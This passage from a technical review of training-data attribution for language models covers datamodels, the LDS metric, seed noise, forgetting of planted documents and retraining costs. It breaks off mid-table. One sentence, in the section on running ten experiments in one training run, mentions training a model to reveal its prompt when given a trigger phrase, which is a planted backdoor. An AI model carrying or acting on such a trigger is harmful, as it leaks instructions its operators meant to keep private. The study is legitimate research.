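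The gain was smaller on the sport and music associations, which are closer to fact recall. Explained variance rose from 58 percent to 67 percent with a single tensor network datamodel and to 73 percent with a combination of several. Datamodels with terms for pairs did no better than the linear one. All these figures come from 15 splits of the same 88 combinations, so the improvement is less certain than it would be with 15 independent datasets. In a news classification task, the new method estimated Shapley values only slightly better than the linear datamodel. KernelSHAP, an existing method designed for Shapley values, was much more accurate than either.

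In the same work, Heidari and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a nonlinear datamodel is reduced to one score per document. They ranked training combinations both by the datamodel's direct predictions and by the sum of the Shapley values computed from it, as the LDS requires. They compared only combinations with the same number of groups, so differences in size could not help either ranking.

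| Datamodel, addition task with eight groups | Correlation from direct predictions | Correlation from summed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| With terms for pairs | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Kernel | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Tensor network | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Summing individual scores roughly halved the correlation for the nonlinear datamodels and left them little better than the linear datamodel. In a version with twelve groups, the tensor network's correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.03, though both figures are low.

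The pyramid question from the previous section shows how this happens. Suppose that two documents say that the pyramid is in Giza and two others say that Giza is in Egypt. A model can answer the question if it has at least one document of each kind. By symmetry, each document has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted recall for any pair is 1/2. But four of the six possible pairs always give the right answer, and the other two never do. Although the Shapley values are exactly right, they give every pair the same prediction, so the LDS is undefined for subsets of this size.

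Heidari and colleagues designed the addition tasks to contain strong interactions, so these losses are probably larger than usual. Linear datamodels worked very well for image classifiers, and Saunshi and colleagues found that the linear fit was good for images that the classifiers got confidently right or confidently wrong. A linear fit is less suited to facts with a few interchangeable sources, and benchmarks of planted facts contain many such facts.

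### Facts with one or two sources

Training on random halves of the corpus works well for estimating the coefficient of a document that alone states a fact, because the document is present in half of the runs, and this even split gives the most precise comparison for a given number of runs. In the ideal example, the document's coefficient equals its full effect of 1. If two documents state the fact, about a quarter of the runs contain neither, half contain one and a quarter contain both, so researchers can measure recall in each case.

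A more serious limitation is that the estimates apply to models trained on half of the text. These models may have learned less about related subjects, and memorized a given document more strongly, than a model trained on the full corpus. In Hubble, models memorized planted texts more strongly when trained on the smaller corpus than on the larger one. Larger subsets are closer to the full corpus, but then fewer runs leave out any given document.

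The LDS has a further problem with rare sources, because it adds up the scores of every document in the subset. Suppose that one document determines recall of a fact and that a method correctly gives it a score of 1. The method should give zero to the other million documents, but it gives them small random scores with a standard deviation of 0.001. It therefore ranks the right document first by a very wide margin. Yet the sum of the small errors varies between random halves with a standard deviation of

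0.001 × √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The presence or absence of the right document also makes the sum vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, so half of the variance in the predictions is error, and the LDS falls to about 0.7 even without training noise. Conversely, if recall also depends slightly on thousands of related documents, a method can get a respectable LDS by scoring those well while missing the one document that states the fact.

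Facts with many sources need smaller subsets, because random halves almost never remove all the sources. If ten documents state a fact, only about one run in 1,024 lacks them all, and 100 runs have a 9 percent chance of including such a run. Lin and colleagues met this problem with planted images designed to make a classifier mislabel a particular picture. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the effect. Only subsets with between 10 and 50 percent of the data showed which images mattered.

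They solve this by drawing a new sampling fraction for each run, so that the runs include both small and large subsets. If every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average effect of adding a document is exactly its Shapley value. The drawback for language models is that training on 10 percent of a corpus produces a much weaker model, which may fail to recall a fact for reasons unrelated to the fact's sources.

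Planted documents avoid this trade-off because researchers can vary the sources and leave everything else in place. For a fact with ten planted documents, they can choose at random how many to include, from 0 to 10, and then choose which ones. Each number comes up about nine times in 100 runs. Comparing the average recall for each number shows the effect of removing anywhere from one document to all ten. Neutral text can replace the omitted documents.

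Hubble randomly assigns copy numbers to texts within a single training run. This takes far less compute than retraining on many random subsets, but it gives an average effect over many texts rather than an effect for each.

A design that varies only the planted documents can't detect contributions from the fixed background. The background should contribute almost nothing for an invented fact with an unguessable answer, but for a real fact, any source the researchers overlooked would remain in every run.

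## How training noise and forgetting limit what can be measured

A removal effect is the difference between a model trained with a document and one trained without it. Two models can differ even when trained on identical data, so an effect smaller than those differences is hard to detect. The size of the effect also depends on when researchers test the model, because what a model learns from a document early in training can fade before training ends.

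### Why two runs on the same data differ

Small differences between runs can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on the same batches with all randomness fixed. Altering a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions early in training, but not later. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialised ones, although further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

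Ordinary runs start with much larger differences, because the seed changes both the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared these two sources in a model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each case. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed, so fixing one source removed little of the variation. Runs may still differ when both are fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) explains, for image generators, that several processors working together can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors.

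Average loss is fairly stable between seeds, but accuracy can vary much more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters differed greatly in benchmark accuracy after training on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was the same. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, reports that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions. Recall of a single fact is likely to vary more than average loss or benchmark accuracy, because the random variation isn't averaged out over many facts.

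Suppose recall of a fact has a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, and removing its sources lowers average recall from 0.60 to 0.50. If researchers train one model with the sources and one without, the difference in recall has a standard deviation of about 0.21. In nearly a third of such experiments, the model trained without the sources would recall the fact better.

### How large an effect 100 questions can detect

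The number of test questions also limits what researchers can detect. Suppose they test one model on 100 questions and a second model, trained without the relevant documents, on 100 different questions of the same kind. If accuracy is near 30 percent in both arms, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. By the usual 5 percent standard of significance, the observed difference must reach about 13 points (1.96 standard errors). A true effect of exactly 13 points would pass this test only half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points. This is the minimum detectable effect. Lowering it to 5 points would take about 1,300 questions per arm.

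Researchers can do better by asking both models the same questions. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so the results are correlated, and the variance of the difference falls:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose both models answer 23 of the 100 questions correctly, only the model trained with the documents answers another 12, and only the model trained without them answers another 2. Accuracy is 35 percent with the documents and 25 percent without them. If the results are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the 10-point difference is 6.4 points, so the difference is not significant. Pairing the results by question lowers the standard error to 3.6 points, which makes the difference significant.

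In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model alone. At 30 percent accuracy on 100 questions, pairing would then reduce the standard error of the difference between two models from 6.5 points to 4.6. Pairing could reduce the error more for models that differ only in a few training documents, because they may give more similar answers than most of the pairs Wang compared.

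### Pairing by seed

Pairing by question does not remove training noise, because all 100 answers still come from the same two models. If one model is better because of its seed, asking more questions only gives a more precise estimate of that accidental difference. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the expected margin from the choice of 1,000 test questions was ±3.4 points, and changing the seed caused about twice as much variation.

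Reducing this noise requires more training runs. If average recall has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, one run per arm gives the difference between arms a standard error of 4.2 points from the seeds alone. Eight runs per arm reduce it to 1.5 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints, which takes less compute than adding runs but smooths out only short-term fluctuations, not lasting differences between seeds.

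Researchers can also give both arms the same set of seeds and compare the runs in pairs. If σ is the standard deviation across seeds, ρ is the correlation between paired runs, and R is the number of pairs, then

standard error = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/R)

Pairing runs that share a seed cuts the standard error by more than half if their results have a correlation of 0.8, but doesn't reduce it if the correlation is zero. Twin runs are identical until the first altered batch, but they may then diverge so far that the shared seed no longer helps.

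### One passage in one batch

An August 2026 experiment by Speck and Shepard shows how a document's effect can shrink while the noise grows. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four conditions at each of eight seeds. They replaced one row of a 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate (the size of the updates) was at its peak.

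The passage under test took up 194 of the row's 1,024 tokens. In the first two conditions, it was about either Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles in 1964, or Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the band. Speck and Shepard matched these two passages so that they changed the batch's gradient by the same amount to within 0.14 percent. In the third condition, the passage was a string of random characters, and the fourth was an untouched twin.

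For each passage, they compared the models that had seen it with the same-seed models that had seen the other person's:

effect = loss on the passage without exposure − loss on the passage with exposure

| | Invented person | Real person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect 50 steps later (nats) | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Effect at the end of training (nats) | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| p-value at the end | 0.25 | 0.71 |
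| Minimum detectable effect at the end (nats) | 0.025 | 0.079 |

The early effects appeared at all eight seeds and raised the probability of each token by about 4 percent on average. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect an effect of either passage.

The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the invented passage. Its early effect was 0.039 nats, and the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.025 at the end, so it would probably have detected the early effect if it had fully persisted. The real passage had an early effect of 0.044, below its final detection limit of 0.079, so it could have kept its whole effect without the experiment detecting it. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the final effect, calculated from the published figures, run from about −0.01 to 0.03 for the invented passage and from −0.07 to 0.05 for the real one.

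The detection limits were high because the runs had become noisier. Judging by the published test results, between step 249 and the end of training, the spread of the effect across seeds more than doubled for the invented passage and grew about sixfold for the real one. Even for the invented passage, reliably detecting a final effect of 0.01 nats would take nearly 40 seeds.

Pairing by seed also helped little by then, at least for the outcome Speck and Shepard had chosen in advance, which was the loss barrier between each altered model and its twin. The loss barrier is the rise in loss along a straight line between the parameters of two models. The results for the two passages had almost no correlation within seeds, so pairing barely reduced the noise. The average barrier differed between the passages by 0.007, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032.

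### Why the untouched twin was the wrong comparison

Comparing an altered run with its untouched twin would have mixed in the effects of the rest of the row and the drift that all the altered runs shared. The gap in per-step loss between altered runs and their twins peaked about 100 steps after the change and followed a similar course whether the new row contained prose or random characters.

The comparison showed a false effect of about 0.05 nats on a passage the models had never seen. The effect had the same sign at all eight seeds and remained significant after correcting for nine tests (p = 0.013), so running more seeds would not have exposed the mistake.

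Speck and Shepard tested only one pair of passages, one model size and one insertion step, and they added the passage measurements after the main plan was fixed. Nicol is real and also appears elsewhere in the training text, so the comparison with Harrington cannot separate the effects of truth and familiarity. Speck and Shepard measured how well the models predicted the passage in its original context, not whether the models could answer questions about it. A larger model, repeated exposure or a later insertion might give a different result.

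### A larger experiment with OLMo 2

Eight seeds were too few to rule out a small lasting effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) found such effects on average in an experiment with thousands of documents. The experiment used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. It inserted new documents into a repeat of mid-training, the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining. The twin without them was the developer's published run with the same seed.

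Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty. They randomly chose one document from each pair to insert in place of existing text and held out the other. For each document, they calculated how much better the new model predicted it than the twin model did, then subtracted the held-out document's gain from the inserted document's.

Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure left an average effect of 0.022 nats per token at the end of the stage, with a standard error of 0.0004. This average is smaller than both of Speck and Shepard's detection limits, so their experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size.

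Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect, but the effect was much harder to establish for individual documents. Its standard deviation across pairs was 0.031, larger than the average. With one threshold for all documents and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, comparing the new model with its twin identified only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. Using separate thresholds for each kind of document and adjusting for noise within each text raised this to 31 percent.

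Changing the seed made little difference. When Banaei and colleagues replaced the same-seed twin with a run that used a different data order, the average effect was the same and they needed 14 pairs instead of 13. More variation came from changes in predictions on held-out documents, probably because the new model had trained on many similar texts. Held-out scientific papers gained 0.042 nats, while inserting a paper added only 0.023. Researchers who plant thousands of facts at once may create the same problem. They can use held-out facts to subtract the average gain, but not the differences between individual facts.

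The experiment also traced forgetting over 23,852 updates.

| When the document entered training | Highest measured effect (nats) | Share left at the end (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents changed the model more, but their effects had more time to fade. Early and late documents both ended with an effect of about 0.018 nats, so testing only the finished model would suggest that it had forgotten nothing. The measured shares of the effect that survived are upper limits, because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after insertion, when some of the effect had probably already faded.

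*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, presents it as a general rule that later data has more influence. In this run, the learning rate schedule cancelled nearly all of that advantage. Hubble's models, by contrast, did not retain texts planted only in the first quarter of training, so the pattern depends on the training setup.

Repetition made the effects easier to see. Eight exposures to a scientific paper produced an average effect of 0.16 nats, and 32 exposures produced 0.73. With eight exposures, the researchers could identify 79 percent of the papers at the same false alarm rate, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Planting more copies is therefore one way to overcome noise, but the measured effect is that of the copies as a group.

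Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the developer's full post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. About 89 percent of the average effect remained, but the correlation between the pairs' effects before and after was only 0.32. An answer key based on the base model could therefore be wrong about individual documents' effects on the assistant, even if the average effect hardly changes.

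### When to label a planted document as a cause

A planting record would list the Harrington passage as the source of any information about Harrington in the model. This label would be well supported fifty steps after insertion, but there is no good evidence for it at the end of training, even though the passage is still the only text about Harrington in the corpus. If an attribution method gave the passage a low score for the finished model, the score would be wrong according to the planting record but not according to retraining.

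Labeling the passage as having no effect would also be wrong, because the confidence interval includes effects of up to 0.03 nats, and Banaei and colleagues' average of 0.022 falls within it. A causal answer key needs a third category for documents whose effects are too uncertain to classify. It should also record which checkpoint the researchers tested and the smallest effect they could have detected.

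*f-INE* (2025) builds this uncertainty into its definition of influence, using a statistical test of whether the results of training with and without an example can be told apart. With enough runs, researchers can classify some documents individually. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 on a corpus of only 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, researchers trained one model on the full corpus and 50 models that each lacked one sequence. Runs with the same seed used the same starting parameters and data order, and the removed sequence left a gap in its batch so that later batches did not shift.

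After averaging over the 50 seeds, two attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 with the leave-one-out effects. In *dattri*, none of nine methods did noticeably better than chance at this task on neural networks. These higher correlations support the suspicion that noise had hidden part of the methods' success, although the methods and data also differed. Each sequence made up a far larger share of this corpus than a document does of a web-scale corpus, so its removal should be easier to detect.

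### How noise lowers the LDS

Seed noise also affects the LDS, which compares an attribution method's predictions with the results of retraining on random subsets. In November 2026, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse published a correction in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*.

Let F be the average output of all possible models trained on a subset, and let V be the variance of F between subsets. Researchers cannot observe F directly. They average the outputs of R models with different seeds, which gives

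observed output = F + noise

If the output of a single model has variance σ² across seeds, the noise in the average has variance σ²/R. This noise is independent of the method's predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. It does increase the variance of the outputs, from V to V + σ²/R. With L = σ²/V as the noise-to-signal ratio, the new variance is V(1 + L/R). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

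measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + L/R)

More subsets do not remove this bias, because the noise in each average stays the same. Vary and colleagues estimated L in three settings. The table applies the formula to a method whose true correlation is 0.50.

| Dataset and model | L | Measured with 1 seed | Measured with 5 seeds | Measured with 20 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
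| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With the usual five seeds, the same method looks clearly worse on CIFAR-10 than on WikiText-2, although its predictions are equally good. LDS differences between datasets can therefore reflect training noise. Comparisons between methods on one dataset are safer because, according to the formula, noise lowers every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor.

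To correct the bias, researchers train at least two models on each subset and estimate σ² from the differences between them. They then subtract σ²/R from the observed variance. Suppose that averages of two runs have a variance of 0.030 between subsets, and that individual runs on the same subset have a variance of 0.020. The noise contributes 0.020/2 = 0.010, which leaves 0.020 for V. A measured correlation of 0.41 becomes

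0.41 × √(0.030/0.020) ≈ 0.50

This derivation uses Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other with a formula that assumes predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The assumption did not hold exactly, especially on WikiText-2, but the conversion errors were below 0.006 in all 220 settings they tested.

The correction also makes better use of a fixed number of training runs. Without it, researchers must choose between using more seeds to reduce the bias and more subsets to make the correlation more precise. In theory, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with ordinary averaging, but only four times as many with the correction. In the experiments, two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the standard five-seed LDS at the same accuracy with half to one-fifth as many runs.

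### Bias from using few subsets

Calculating a rank correlation from a small number of subsets introduces another bias. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. If M is the number of subsets, ρ is the ordinary Spearman correlation, and τ is Kendall's correlation (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order), then

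unbiased estimate = ((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2)

The earlier example of four subsets had a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Five of its six pairs were in the right order, so τ is 4/6 and the corrected estimate is 1.0. This does not mean the predictions were perfect, because the formula is only right on average and a single estimate from four subsets is very imprecise. The formula is useful for the LDS because researchers average the correlations of many queries, which reduces random errors but not the bias.

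On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Four subsets came within about 3 percent of the score from 300 subsets. However, each subset's output in this test was an average over 40 seeds, so even four subsets required 160 trained models.

Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on the particular model used to compute them. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging scores over independently trained models as effective but computationally demanding, and proposes substitutes that need less compute. Vary and colleagues found that they could usually predict the LDS of a large group of models from just two models, because noise in the scores lowers the correlation in the same way as noise in the retrained outputs.

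### What the language results leave open

The two language tests fine-tuned pretrained models, GPT-2 and BERT. Every GPT-2 run started from the same parameters, so the noise came only from the order of the data and from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The image classifiers started from random parameters, which may partly explain their much higher ratio. The results of Kwok and colleagues also suggest that pretraining from scratch would be noisier than fine-tuning, but Vary and colleagues did not measure L for pretraining.

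The ratio also depends on what the researchers vary. In these tests, each subset left out half of the training data, which can change the outputs considerably. If researchers vary only a few planted documents, and the model has forgotten most of what it learned from them, V may be close to zero. At L = 100, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.11 with five seeds. Recovering the true value through the correction would require a precise estimate of V, and therefore many more runs.

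## What exact retraining costs at pretraining scale

Averaging over more seeds reduces training noise, but each seed requires another training run. A run takes less than half a day for a very small language model and costs thousands of dollars for a larger one. Measuring one document at a time takes far more runs than anyone can afford at that scale, but researchers can still measure causal effects by testing many facts in the same run.

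### Operations per run

A common rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more.

Chang and colleagues trained 8 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens, so their run took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

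The standard LDS protocol trains 500 models, each on half of the corpus, which takes as much compute as 250 full runs, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Leaving out each of the corpus's 365 million passages in turn would take 365 million runs and 2.8 × 10³⁰ operations.

Speck and Shepard trained 124-million-parameter models on 2.5 billion tokens each. One run took about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations and 9.8 hours. The 8-billion-parameter run took about 4,100 times as many operations.

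### GPU-hours and dollars

Hubble measures training time, which lets us convert operations to GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues report that training on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 A100 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger run used 64 GPUs for about five days. At the same rate, training the larger model on 160 billion tokens would take about 12,200 GPU-hours.

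*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists a rental price of $1.38 per hour for this type of A100, checked on 8 October 2026. The table uses this price throughout.

| Experiment | Runs | Operations | A100 GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124M parameters, 2.5B tokens | 1 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 10 | $14 |
| All of Speck and Shepard's runs | 32 | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 315 | $435 |
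| With-and-without pair, 1B parameters, 100B tokens | 2 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2,260 | $3,100 |
| With-and-without pair, 8B parameters, 100B tokens | 2 | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 15,240 | $21,000 |
| 8B parameters, 160B tokens | 1 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 12,200 | $17,000 |
| Standard LDS protocol at that size | 500 on half the data | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Leaving out each passage at that size | 365 million | 2.8 × 10³⁰ | 4.5 trillion | $6.1 trillion |

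The first two rows assume that Speck and Shepard used one A100 for each run, which they do not state. The assumption is plausible because their runs would then have performed operations at a little under a third of the speed of Hubble's 8-billion-parameter run.

The dollar figures are rough because rental prices vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price for the newer H100 was $3.53 an hour, almost 30 percent above the transaction price. An H100 costs about twice as much per hour as an A100, so it saves money only if it trains more than about twice as fast.

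A project also needs more compute than its final runs use. Hubble used 200,000 GPU-hours, and at the measured rates, the models that Wei and colleagues describe account for about 126,000 of them. Early experiments and less efficient setups probably explain much of the rest.

At this size, a large AI company could afford the LDS protocol, but most university groups could not. With 64 GPUs, as in Hubble's larger runs, it would take more than five years. Vary and colleagues reduced the number of runs by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3 in a GPT-2 test. A similar reduction here would lower the cost to between $1.3 million and $1.8 million, though they tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

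No one could run a separate retraining for every passage. It would take a million A100s about 500 years, and with only one run per passage, noise would still hide most of the effects. Testing even a single passage can be expensive. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.01 nats in Speck and Shepard's experiment would take nearly 40 seeds in each of two arms, or about 80 runs, and would cost about $1,100 at their scale. The same test would cost about $1.3 million for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, if the noise were the same.

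Commercial models train on much more text. Wei and colleagues report that Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that figure, training the 8-billion-parameter version would take about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 94 times as many as the run on 160 billion tokens. At Hubble's rate, one with-and-without pair would cost about $3.2 million and the LDS protocol almost $400 million. The leading models of 2026 probably took far more compute than this small model.

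### Many facts in one pair of runs

Training a pair of 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each costs about $21,000. This yields one noisy comparison if the models differ in the documents for one fact, but the cost falls to about $4 per fact if they differ in the documents for 5,000 invented facts.

Speck and Shepard concluded that they would spend the same budget on more pairs of passages rather than more seeds. Sharing a seed barely reduced the noise, so testing a new pair would have taken the same compute as adding a seed, and it would also have shown whether the result held for other passages.

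With many facts, researchers can also make the comparison within one model, as in Hubble, by randomly assigning each fact a number of copies:

average effect of k copies = average recall of facts with k copies − average recall of facts with none

Random assignment makes the two groups equally difficult on average. A seed that produces a better or worse model overall tends to raise or lower recall in both groups, so comparing the groups cancels much of that variation.

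Suppose a model recalls 30 percent of 1,000 planted facts and 10 percent of 1,000 held-out ones. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/1000 + 0.1 × 0.9/1000) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. This does not include variation between seeds, which only more runs would reveal.

The groups can differ in size. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 texts at zero copies and at one copy, but typically used a tenth as many at 256 copies as at one. Fewer texts are enough when they are strongly memorised, because the results are nearly uniform. At 97 percent accuracy, 100 texts give a standard error of 1.7 points, close to the 1.4 points that 1,000 texts give at 30 percent accuracy.

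### Interference between planted facts

For this comparison to give the effect of planting a fact by itself, the other planted facts must not change the result. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. It could fail if the model learns a format the planted facts share, if the facts compete for the same answer, or if they take up too much of the corpus.

A control model trained without any planted facts can reveal the average interference. Suppose recall is as follows:

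| | Model with planted facts (%) | Control model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts chosen for planting | 62 | 2 |
| Held-out facts | 7 | 2 |

The model trained on planted text recalls 7 percent of the held-out facts instead of 2 percent, so 5 points came from documents about other facts. The remaining 55 points are the average effect of planting a fact's own documents in a corpus that already contains all the others. The effect might differ in a corpus with only one planted fact. Researchers could test this by planting 500 facts in one model's corpus and 5,000 in another's, then comparing recall at a given number of copies.

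At Hubble's rate, the three extra models that Wei and colleagues trained to check for interference between categories of planted text took about 3,400 GPU-hours, or $4,700. Averages like theirs can miss some interference between individual texts. If one biography makes a second easier to recall and a third harder, the two changes may cancel out.

A smaller corpus also puts more planted texts in each batch. In Hubble, a batch contained 17 on average when the corpus had 100 billion tokens, and 3.4 when it had 500 billion. Even in the smaller corpus, planted text stayed far below 3 percent of the data. Wei and colleagues note that in earlier research, repeated data degraded models above that level.

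### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) extended the idea from many facts to many unrelated experiments. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and carried out ten experiments during the run. One planted facts about invented entities, another inserted answers to test questions, and a third trained the model to reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase. Together the experiments changed 1.8 percent of the training tokens.

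The published OLMo-2-1B served as the control, so they did not have to train one. For each experiment,

estimated effect = outcome in the model with all ten experiments − outcome in the published model

This equals the effect of the experiment by itself if the experiments are independent. Bordt and Pawelczyk define experiments as independent when each one's outcome has the same distribution whether it runs alone or alongside any combination of the others. Testing this completely would require a training run for each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

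To save compute, they started from a partly trained checkpoint and trained briefly on data from one experiment at a time, which replaced about 1 percent of the ordinary text. After each short run, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They also did one short run with the data from all the experiments together. If experiment A affects experiment B, training on A's data should change B's outcome.

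The test can detect interference when it exists. Bordt and Pawelczyk first applied it to standard benchmarks, and training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects between their own ten experiments, though the test was unsuitable for the one on verbatim memorisation. Because the test uses only a few steps of concentrated training, it may also miss interactions that develop slowly during a full run.

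Other checks gave similar results. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the new model scored 55.15 percent and the published one 55.51 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had each used separate models. This is weaker evidence that the experiments were independent, because the results matched general patterns rather than exact effect sizes. For example, test questions inserted 144 times raised accuracy by 19 points, less than in the original study. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute the smaller gain to forgetting, but the other experiments could also have contributed.

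They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. That warning applies to planted facts, because thousands of biographies with the same structure are much more alike than a set of biographies and a trigger phrase. Independence between the ten experiments therefore does not show that individual facts are independent of one another.

Their experiment with invented facts also addressed forgetting. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the likelihood the model assigned to the planted knowledge and adjusted how often that knowledge appeared in later training data. By the end, the likelihood was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions about the invented entities correctly. This method helps researchers avoid completing a run only to find that the model has forgotten the planted facts. But the number of copies then depends on how well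 the model is learning, so researchers can't treat it as randomly assigned when they estimate the effect of repetition.

### Estimating effects from saved checkpoints

Without training any new models, Lesci and colleagues estimated how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. They used Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints and a known order of training data.

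Their simplest estimator subtracts the average log-probability of held-out texts from that of texts in a training batch, both measured at the same checkpoint. It works if the texts the model trained on were chosen at random. In practice the two groups can differ, for instance if the developer removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set.

A second estimator, called difference-in-differences, allows for such a gap. It compares how much each group improved after the model trained on the batch:

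effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (held-out texts after − held-out texts before)

Suppose the average log-probability per token of the trained texts rises from −3.00 just before the batch to −2.80 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for held-out texts rises from −3.10 to −2.95. The simple estimator gives −2.80 − (−2.95) = 0.15, but the trained texts were already 0.10 higher before the model saw them. Difference-in-differences subtracts the held-out texts' rise from the trained texts' rise, which gives 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.

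Lesci and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that both groups would have improved by the same amount without training on the batch. The second, no anticipation, is that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. They showed that parallel trends is a weaker assumption than random assignment. They also used deduplicated training data to reduce the risk that repeated texts would distort the results.

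They applied the method to models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scoring 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints. For the largest model, this took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly half a percent of the compute for one pass through its training data.

Larger models retained more, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern in a 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well, which suggests that researchers could use small pilot runs to plan when to plant facts. For many parts of the training data, the effect was no longer statistically significant after one pass through the corpus.

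These results concern prediction of the training text itself. For fact attribution, researchers would compare recall of the facts stated in a batch with recall of held-out facts. The parallel trends assumption would often fail for natural facts. Recall of facts about a famous person may keep rising because many later documents mention that person, while recall of obscure facts stays flat. Planting invented facts at random times would make the assumption much safer.

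### Averages instead of individual effects

All these savings come from averaging over texts. Pythia's checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the training data between two checkpoints as one group. Each group contained about a million sequences, and they sampled 100 of them. This gives the average effect for the group, which is weak evidence about the effect of any particular document.

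An average can also hide large differences between facts. If planting raises average recall by 20 points, it may have made every fact slightly easier to recall, or it may have taught the model a fifth of the facts completely. The difference matters for an answer key because, in the second case, four fifths of the planted documents had no effect that the test could detect.

Planted facts with unguessable answers are an exception, because a model that can recall a random identifier must have learned it from the documents that contain it, taken as a group. Lesci and colleagues point out that studies use the same reasoning when they count a text as memorised whenever a model can reproduce it. This reasoning is sound for long and complex strings but not for short or simple ones.

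To measure each document's contribution, researchers still have to vary the documents separately, and noise means they also have to repeat the training. The table compares the main designs but omits shortcuts that do not retrain from the start. The examples are among the largest with language models, though researchers have run some designs at that size only in fine-tuning.

| Design | New training runs | What it identifies | Large example |
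| --- | --- | --- | --- |
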